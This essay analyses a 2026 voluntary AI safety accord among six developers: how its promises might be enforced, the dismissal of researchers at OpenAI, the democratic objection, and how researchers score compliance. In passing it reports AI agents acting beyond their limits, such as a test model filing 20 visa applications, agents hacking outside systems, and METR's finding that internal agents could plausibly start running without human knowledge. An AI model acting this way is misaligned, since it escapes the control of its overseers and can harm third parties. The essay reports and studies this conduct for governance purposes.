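Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". Deadlines make a broken promise easier to see. Nobody could have said in October that Meta was late, but on 1 January someone can ask it for its auditor's name.

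A company that misses a date faces no automatic penalty under the Accord, and the December statement, as CNA reports it, doesn't add one. Mondaq points out that the Accord also names no supervising agency and doesn't require companies to publish their audits. Of the four steps, companies have to announce only the process for internal controls, so a company could fail to hire an auditor without the public finding out.

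Missing a deadline could still hurt a company politically. The task force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) counts from the task force's creation on 4 October, which would make the report due on 1 February. Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) counts from the adoption of the task force's charter on 15 October, which would make it due on 12 February. Either way, the report is due within two weeks of the last deadline, and a company's failure to act by then would be a good argument for compulsory rules.

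Officials have already asked for more than the Accord contains. Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The task force responded by telling AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report, the task force described the instruction as a national security duty and not a voluntary step, but the report didn't specify how anyone would monitor compliance or what the sanctions would be.

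The demand probably had no legal force. About a week later, Clayton was still citing the visa incident as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, which suggests that reporting wasn't yet mandatory. Anthropic answered anyway, telling the task force that the activity had stopped and publishing a report on several incidents. The White House can evidently get information and explanations from these companies by pressuring them. We don't know whether it would punish a company that refused.

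### How a voluntary promise acquires legal effect

A promise that no court would enforce as a contract can still create legal trouble for a company that lies about keeping it or repeats it in a document the law enforces.

| Route | Who can enforce it | Has anyone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal deception law | FTC | It is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI |
| State consumer protection law | State attorneys general, and consumers in many states | Nine states have sued OpenAI, over ChatGPT and not over a joint agreement |
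| Securities law | SEC and investors | No known case over a joint AI safety agreement |
| California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | No known case |
| Illinois's audit law | Probably the state's attorney general | No known case |
| Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | No known case |

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Suppose a developer promises to hire an auditor by 31 December, misses the deadline and admits it. The FTC would struggle to show that the company had deceived a customer. It would have a much easier case if the company instead falsely told business customers that an independent auditor had checked its models.

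The FTC has done this before with a voluntary scheme, the Safe Harbor framework of 2000, under which American companies could promise to follow European privacy principles. In January 2014 twelve companies settled FTC charges that they had claimed to be members after letting their certification lapse. They paid no fine, but each accepted an order not to misrepresent its participation again. Breaking such an order can be expensive. Google accepted an FTC order over privacy in 2011 and paid $22.5 million the next year to settle a charge that it had violated the order.

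The Accord would be harder to enforce this way. Safe Harbor had a membership list and written principles, so the FTC could check whether a company's certificate was current, but there is no similar record to show whether a developer's controls are "robust".

The FTC's current inquiry began in the summer of 2026, before the Accord. On 14 October the agency sent compulsory demands for documents to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, cites a person familiar with the demands, who said each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make top executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026) but declined to say more, so the details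 come only from Curi's one source. Neither article mentions the Accord.

The FTC may be able to act even if a developer hasn't broken a promise. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the FTC has acted against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to secure consumers' data. It could make a similar argument about a developer whose agents break into other people's systems. In September, Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable for harm when agents they instruct in security tests end up hacking someone.

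As FTC chairman, Ferguson is investigating two companies that he is also asking, as joint head of the task force, to cooperate with a voluntary agreement. Holding both jobs gives him unusual leverage, since a company under investigation has good reason to meet the Accord's deadlines. It could also tempt him to go easy on a company that has pleased the White House. If he closed an investigation, the public would have difficulty telling whether the case was weak or he was doing the company a favour.

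**State consumer law.** On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. They accuse it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and exposing children to harm, and they seek civil penalties and court orders (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). They also cite the hacking incidents (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Florida had filed a similar suit in June. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users and would keep improving them. No court has ruled on the claims.

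None of these suits depends on a joint agreement, but they show that plaintiffs can use a case about misleading statements to seek limits on AI development. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Dario Amodei wants Congress to pass similar limits on self-improvement. A judge may well decide that a consumer protection suit is the wrong place for such a rule.

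**Securities disclosure.** A company that sells shares may not mislead investors about facts that matter to them. The Brazilian mining company Vale published reassuring statements about the safety of its dams, one of which collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. The SEC sued Vale for misleading investors, partly through its sustainability reports, and the company paid $55.9 million to settle in 2023. An AI developer that falsely told investors it had complied with the Accord would risk a similar suit. That risk became more pressing for Anthropic when it listed in November 2026, because its shares now have a public price that could fall if a false statement were exposed.

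Vague statements carry less legal risk for a company, because American courts often dismiss investors' suits over general claims to be responsible or to have strong controls. The courts' reasoning is that no sensible investor would rely on such claims. The loose language that let six companies sign the Accord therefore also protects them from shareholder suits.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce the law, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

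Writing a joint promise into a company's California framework is the most direct way to turn it into a duty. If Google included the Accord's outside audit in its framework and then skipped the audit, the attorney general could seek a penalty for that alone. But Google could later remove the promise, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of a penalty also gives cautious companies a reason to keep joint promises out of their frameworks. Anthropic, for example, could put promises it doesn't want the state to enforce in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it keeps separate from its California framework.

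In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. The attorney general has not announced a case, so it is still unclear how a court would treat an ambiguous promise.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but a developer could comply by explaining that it uses them very little. Illinois requires an outside audit. For companies the Illinois law covers, the Accord's third layer is therefore no longer purely voluntary, though the value of an audit under either the law or the Accord depends on how much the auditor can see.

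The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit held its assets for a charitable purpose, so they could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. In return for not doing so, they obtained several promises. OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions, and the chair of the Safety and Security Committee may observe their board meetings. Within a year, the nonprofit had to have at least two directors who did not sit on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI also agreed to notify the attorneys general before significant changes to its governance.

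These promises are stronger than the Accord because OpenAI made them to officials who could sue, in exchange for something it badly needed. They could also indirectly support a joint agreement. If OpenAI Group's board abandoned a joint testing promise because it wanted to protect revenue, the attorneys general could ask whether the directors had considered only the mission. Private citizens generally can't enforce such conditions, so enforcement depends largely on how closely two state offices with many other duties monitor the company. Anyone can easily check one condition, the separation of the two boards, because the one-year deadline for it passed in October 2026.

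### Employees as an internal constituency

Employees know things about a model that regulators have to subpoena. They are also hard to replace, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023 when most of the staff threatened to quit after it fired Sam Altman. But they have no vote on company policy, and most of them can speak only about their own part of the work.

In July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to slow AI development. One signer, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, put the number of signatures at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier laboratories, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. If her guess is about right, nearly a tenth of staff were willing to make this request in public. The letter doesn't show what the rest think,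 and some may have agreed but been afraid to sign.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Doing so required little of them, because the signers asked governments to act and did not demand that any company slow down alone. The endorsements still helped employees, because a company that has publicly agreed with 1,386 people about a danger finds it harder to call someone an alarmist for raising it later.

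OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, around the beginning of October. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their account. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company gave his communication with METR as the only reason, with no details and nothing in writing. OpenAI accused Wang of accessing an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

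OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that all three researchers had violated its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, in Financial Express, quotes the company's research leaders as saying that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. The leaders added that the company would be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and generally keeps employment matters private.

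Outsiders can't check either account. The three researchers made specific claims under their own names, but they had an obvious interest in which account people believed. So did OpenAI, which has not said publicly what the further breach was. Employers often have good reasons for not disclosing this, including the privacy of the people they dismissed. Both sides could also be partly right, since a company can find a real violation because it was looking for one. thezvi, a critic of OpenAI, observes that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, but this is better evidence of OpenAI's reputation than of what happened.

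Balesni had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but the November agreement between the two showed that this fear was wrong.

The three former employees sent their open letter to OpenAI's directors and its Safety and Security Committee, among others. They asked the company to keep working with outside researchers, to preserve people's ability to monitor what models do, and to protect open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. The former employees still warned that their dismissal was discouraging colleagues from speaking. That could be true even if OpenAI's account is correct, because an engineer who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't know which conversations with an evaluator are safe.

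SB 53 would only partly help such an engineer. It protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company who can deal with it. It doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. A developer that wants the Accord's outside evaluation to work could protect those reports itself by writing a rule on what staff may tell the evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

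### The democratic objection

Critics of these agreements object that a few executives are deciding how much risk everyone else must accept. The objection holds even if the executives are honest. Suppose releasing a model now, without another six months of tests, carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill a million people and destroy the company, which is worth $1 trillion. The company's expected loss is $1 billion, so if waiting would cost it $5 billion, it does better by releasing now. For everyone else, the expected loss is 1,000 deaths. At $10 million each, a little less than US agencies typically use to weigh safety rules, that comes to $10 billion, twice what the company would lose by waiting.

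The public might still choose the release, because a delay would also postpone new medicines or cheaper services, but nobody would have asked them. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so the gap between its loss and everyone else's grows with the size of the accident.

An elected president's involvement complicates the objection. Trump convened the companies and signed the Accord, and voters can judge his party for it. But he didn't submit the text to Congress or invite public comment, and the Accord gives neither him nor his successors any power over the companies.

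Secrecy makes accountability harder. In June Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. Nolan reported that officials met the leading developers at the White House in early August to discuss the unpublished rules. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, asked the administration to publish them. It argued that Congress needed to see the rules to write its own law, and that public oversight of government "sits at the heart of our democratic system". Publication would be equally useful to opponents of stricter rules.

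#### Legislatures can override the companies

Defenders reply that private agreements last only as long as legislatures allow. California, Illinois and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has the AI Act, so the reply has some support. A company can't use the Accord as a defence against any of these laws.

Congress has been much less active. By early December 2026 it had passed no law making the Accord's four layers compulsory, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for federal rules. The White House had proposed that Congress override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary that no editor had yet checked. If Congress agreed, it might override SB 53 and so remove the best existing way to enforce a joint promise. An accident at an American laboratory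 could also hurt people in other countries, but they cannot vote for Congress, and their own parliaments can regulate only what companies do within their borders.

#### Private action is faster

California's legislature took from January to September 2025 to pass SB 53, which came into force the following January. The six companies agreed the Accord in about a week, but they didn't set a deadline until December, and the minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until four months after the signing. The Accord therefore took roughly a third as long as the law to reach the point where a company has to do something. That speed is an advantage when models improve every few months, though a smaller one than the signing ceremony suggested. The law took longer but includes penalties.

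The speed of private agreements also doesn't justify keeping them once a legislature has had time to act. The companies that joined the White House commitments in 2023 intended to keep them until regulation replaced them. A stricter rule would end an agreement on a fixed date unless a legislature endorsed it, but the Accord has no such date.

#### Public participation can be built in

Some companies have tried asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. The experiment showed that a developer can use public opinion to train a model. But Anthropic chose the question, and it covered how a chatbot should behave, not whether to build a dangerous model or how long to test it.

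Outsiders could comment on successive drafts of the EU Code, a safety agreement, but developers also had separate workshops, which campaign groups complained about. Public seats on an industry body would let outsiders vote as well as comment, provided the developers didn't choose who filled them.

The Accord had no public stage before the signing. Crowell & Moring report that the task force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies before making its recommendations. These groups can still influence a future law, but it is too late for them to change what the six companies promised. Nothing published so far obliges the task force to explain why it accepted or rejected their advice.

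## How researchers study and compare these arrangements

Researchers mostly have to rely on what a company publishes to learn whether it kept a safety promise or how it came to make one. Some score the company's conduct against the agreement it signed. Others compare the wording of several agreements, reconstruct one decision from documents and interviews, or study what happened when another industry tried to regulate itself.

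### Scoring conduct against promises

The most detailed scoring of a joint safety agreement covers the White House commitments of 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that keep the original wording. For example, the promise to protect unreleased models from theft became three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access.

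Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 signatories on every indicator, giving 480 scores each. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only where they found evidence that the company had kept that part of its promise. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. Scoring by coin toss would produce about 50% agreement, so 76% suggests that the scores depended considerably on judgement.

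The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed last, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The study doesn't show that joining the Forum makes a company keep its promises. The Forum's members are large developers that already published long reports on their models, and companies earned one of the 30 points largely by belonging to the Forum. The study also doesn't compare the companies' conduct before and after July 2023, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything.

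Some of the averages are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues give the average for protecting models from theft as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which fails all three indicators in the lower figure and meets all three in the higher one. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is misleading because half the companies had no models that made sound or images, and most of these passed by default. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%.

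#### What to do about silence

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero if its documents fell short or if they found no documents. To see how much this choice matters, suppose companies P and Q have each made ten commitments.

| Company | Shown to be met | Broken | Undisclosed | Score if silence counts as failure | Score if silence is left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6/10 = 60% | 6/7 = 86% |
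| Q | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7/10 = 70% | 7/10 = 70% |

Q ranks above P if researchers count silence as failure, but below P if they leave silence out. P may have kept between six and nine of its ten commitments, so its true score is between 60% and 90%.

If a score excludes commitments that a company has published nothing about, it rewards secrecy. If P could hide its one broken commitment, its score would rise from 86% to 100%. Counting unreported commitments as failures removes that reward, but it penalises a company that has a good reason not to publish, such as keeping details of its security from thieves. A researcher can avoid choosing between these methods by reporting how many commitments the company kept, how many it broke and how many it published nothing about. That would help readers interpret a score like Apple's 13%, which could mean that Apple did little or that it disclosed little.

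The same problem will affect any early score of the Accord. Of the three steps that CNA lists for 31 December, companies have to announce only one, the process for their internal controls. A company that announces that process but says nothing about the other two steps would score 33% under one rule and 100% under the other.

#### Counting the Seoul frameworks

The Seoul commitments are easier to track because signatories promised to publish a safety framework. In December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories as having broken the promise, a compliance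 rate of 60%. Accepting IBM's and Samsung's documents would raise the rate to 70%.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published three of the twelve frameworks on METR's list before they signed the Seoul agreement, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The agreement therefore led at most nine companies to publish a framework, and possibly fewer, since some of them might have done so anyway.

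Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that developers pay outsiders to check whether they follow their frameworks, and notes that Anthropic and G42 had already promised such reviews. Campaigners do some of this checking without being asked. The Midas Project argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that developers tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Its cases are evidence that this can happen, but they don't show how often, because a watchdog looks for violations.

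#### Grading by experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and relies more on judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and the Accord. It sorted 37 indicators into six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the developers in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their letter grades.

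Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Letter grades exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition because its average was 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. Anthropic, at 2.66, just missed a B−.

The index also partly measures whether a company cooperates with the institute or agrees with it. One indicator credits companies for answering the institute's survey, and another for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Five of the nine companies answered the survey. xAI, which had always answered before, did not, and it dropped from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers had serious complaints about its safety work, but they also had less information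 about that work than before.

The reviewers also looked at lobbying, which most scores leave out. They concluded that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' positions on legislation. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative. The finding about pauses is more certain than the grades because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

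The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. Inside access can reduce this problem. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its researchers examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and unpublished information about how the companies used them. They concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. An outside scorer could hardly have learned this from published policies. But METR could study only companies that gave it access, and it assessed models and safeguards, not how executives decide what to sign.

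### Comparing the texts

Researchers can compare the wording of agreements and frameworks without the companies' cooperation, and others can easily repeat the comparison. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the twelve published frameworks for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some kind of accountability and a way to update the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, and only seven commit the company to testing what a model can do when someone tries hard to draw out its abilities.

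Researchers can also use METR's counts to check which companies' policies include the central Seoul promise, which was not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks the company couldn't keep below its thresholds. Nine frameworks include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development, but only six include both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. On a strict reading, six of the 20 signatories had turned the whole promise into company policy by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say four of those six have weakened their promises to pause, so the number may now be lower.

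Counting a policy's elements doesn't distinguish firm promises from loose ones. METR counts xAI among the companies with capability thresholds, although the passage it quotes mentions thresholds that xAI "may utilize". Similar thresholds can also work differently. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays fixed even if other companies release dangerous models. Meta's "uniquely enable" test has no fixed baseline.

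Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the quality of 12 frameworks by scoring each on 65 weighted criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers consider natural for such a young field. They were more concerned that the commitments were too vague for anyone to predict a company's decisions or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. If they are right, better evidence about companies' conduct won't be enough to score them, because the commitments don't specify what would count as a breach.

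Researchers can compare laws in the same way. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers American state bills and international rules up to June 2026 and identifies four recurring measures for frontier developers. The state proposals that became law were modest and resembled what companies already did. Legislators may have copied sensible practices, or companies may have lobbied successfully for rules they already met, and the texts are consistent with both explanations.

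### Tracing one decision

To find out why a text changed, a researcher has to reconstruct who asked for what and when, a method political scientists call process tracing. The shortening of the EU Code's safety chapter is a good case for this method, because either lobbying by Google and Meta or the chairs' wish for a simpler text could explain it.

If lobbying caused the change, the companies must have made their request before the chairs rewrote the text. But an earlier request wouldn't prove much, because many participants wanted a simpler Code. Much stronger evidence would be an unusual phrase from one company's private submission appearing in the next draft, or a chair's note from the time giving the reason for the change. The public drafts and objections are enough to check the timing, but the stronger evidence, if it exists, is in private files.

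Interviews could fill some of the gaps. According to Wang and colleagues, in 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven companies that signed the White House commitments how they had carried them out, and six replied. Wang and colleagues also describe Kogen's 2024 study of an earlier index that ranked technology companies on their respect for users' rights. Kogen read internal documents from the organisation behind the index and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She found that the index had given campaigners clear, newsworthy information.

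Neither project asked how a company had decided what to sign. The Future of Life Institute didn't ask this either in its survey, which covers whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices. To find out, an interviewer would have to ask who first read the draft, which clauses the lawyers objected to, who could have refused to sign and whether anyone seriously considered refusing. People tend to remember their own part favorably, and current employees may need permission to talk. The interviewer would therefore want to speak to people from several departments, including some who lost the argument, and compare their memories with dated documents.

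Even a very good account of one decision may not apply to another. Establishing that Zuckerberg's draft shaped the Accord, for example, would reveal little about how Google decided to sign the EU Code.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Older industries have longer records to study. The closest well-studied case is Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group for chemical companies, adopted in October 1989. The 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

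Every member of the association had to accept the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but didn't specify how much. Companies graded their own progress each year and sent the result to the association, which had never expelled a member for doing badly.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. In 1990, 130 of the companies belonged to the programme, and in 1996, 160 did. The remaining chemical companies served as the comparison group. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals.

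A pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of methanol, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated how much a facility of the same size and industry would normally emit, and subtracted that from the facility's actual emissions. A positive result meant the facility was dirtier than its peers. A company counted as improving if its average result across facilities fell from one year to the next.

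Companies dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. King and Lenox then ran a stricter test that compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. Companies still improved more slowly as members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The test had little statistical power because few companies joined or left after 1990. It is safer to conclude that King and Lenox found no sign that the programme sped up members' improvement than that it made members worse.

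The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at roughly the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies outside it. They add that more careful reporting by members could also explain their result, since it would make members look dirtier than they were.

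By 2002 the industry could reply that the study described an old version of the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative as saying that a modern management system had replaced the codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from King's own business school, Tuck, cites a federal report and credits the research with helping to bring about improvements. Lenox's *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) draws on the original study and two follow-ups, but he was an author of all three.

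Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tested the programme independently in two papers published in 2013. In one, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In the other, they found that membership reduced accidents. Companies may have worked harder on accidents because people outside the industry are more likely to notice an explosion than a factory's routine emissions.

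#### What carries over to AI

AI developers also share a reputation, so a careless company can harm a careful one. Like the chemical codes, the Accord requires companies to have certain teams and procedures but sets no level of safety they must reach. King and Lenox warn that a common standard can work as a "smoke screen" when outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones. After an accident, an AI company could likewise use its signature as evidence of care, whatever it had done to prevent the accident.

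The Accord improves on the original Responsible Care in one respect, by requiring an outside auditor or evaluator from the start. King and Lenox thought that self-regulation might need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". The Accord's evaluators could be well informed, but they have no penalties to impose.

King and Lenox's statistical method doesn't work for the Accord, because they had hundreds of non-members to compare with, while the Accord has six signatories and very few comparable companies outside it. Even Microsoft and Amazon had accepted the three earlier agreements, so they don't show how a company behaves without any agreement. With so few companies, one accident or one new product could determine the result.

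AI also has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. The most feared accidents are rare, so a researcher might instead count smaller events, such as an agent leaving its test environment, relative to how much the company uses its agents. Companies would have to define and report these events in the same way. Even then, the counts would be hard to compare, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that barely looks.

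But because there are so few major AI developers, a few well-funded evaluators could examine each one in detail, which nobody could have done for 1,500 chemical companies.

### A comparison grid for new agreements

The grid below compares the four agreements on eight questions. "None" means that the published terms contain no such provision, and "unknown" means that the information may exist but isn't public. The entries for the Accord rely partly on Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, which lists who signed for each company, and Business Standard's *US AI accord*, which notes that the text establishes no common government-appointed auditor.

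| Question | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | The Accord, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First draft: who wrote it? | Unknown | Unknown | 13 independent experts | Zuckerberg, according to unnamed sources |
| Authority: who approved it in each company? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Top executives signed. Board approval unknown |
| Mandate: what limits did negotiators have? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
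| Conditions: does a promise depend on rivals? | None | None | Only in exceptional cases, under marginal-risk clauses | None |
| Membership: how many signed? | 16 | 20 | 21, plus xAI for one chapter (September 2026) | 6 |
| Verification: who checks? | No common mechanism | No common mechanism. Published frameworks allow outside criticism | The AI Office | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee |
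| Sanction: what follows a breach? | None | None | None in the Code itself, but the Commission can impose fines under the AI Act | None |
| Exit: how does a promise end? | When regulation covers the same issues. Early withdrawal unknown | Unknown | Firms have left the list. Procedure unknown | No end date. Withdrawal procedure unknown |

Anyone using the grid for a new agreement should date each entry and note whether it comes from a document, a named person or an unnamed source. Reading the four texts more closely won't fill in the mandate row, because companies keep their negotiating instructions private. The Accord's verification entry should become more specific much sooner than the mandate row, once the companies have hired their auditors. A useful update would name each auditor and describe what the company lets it examine.
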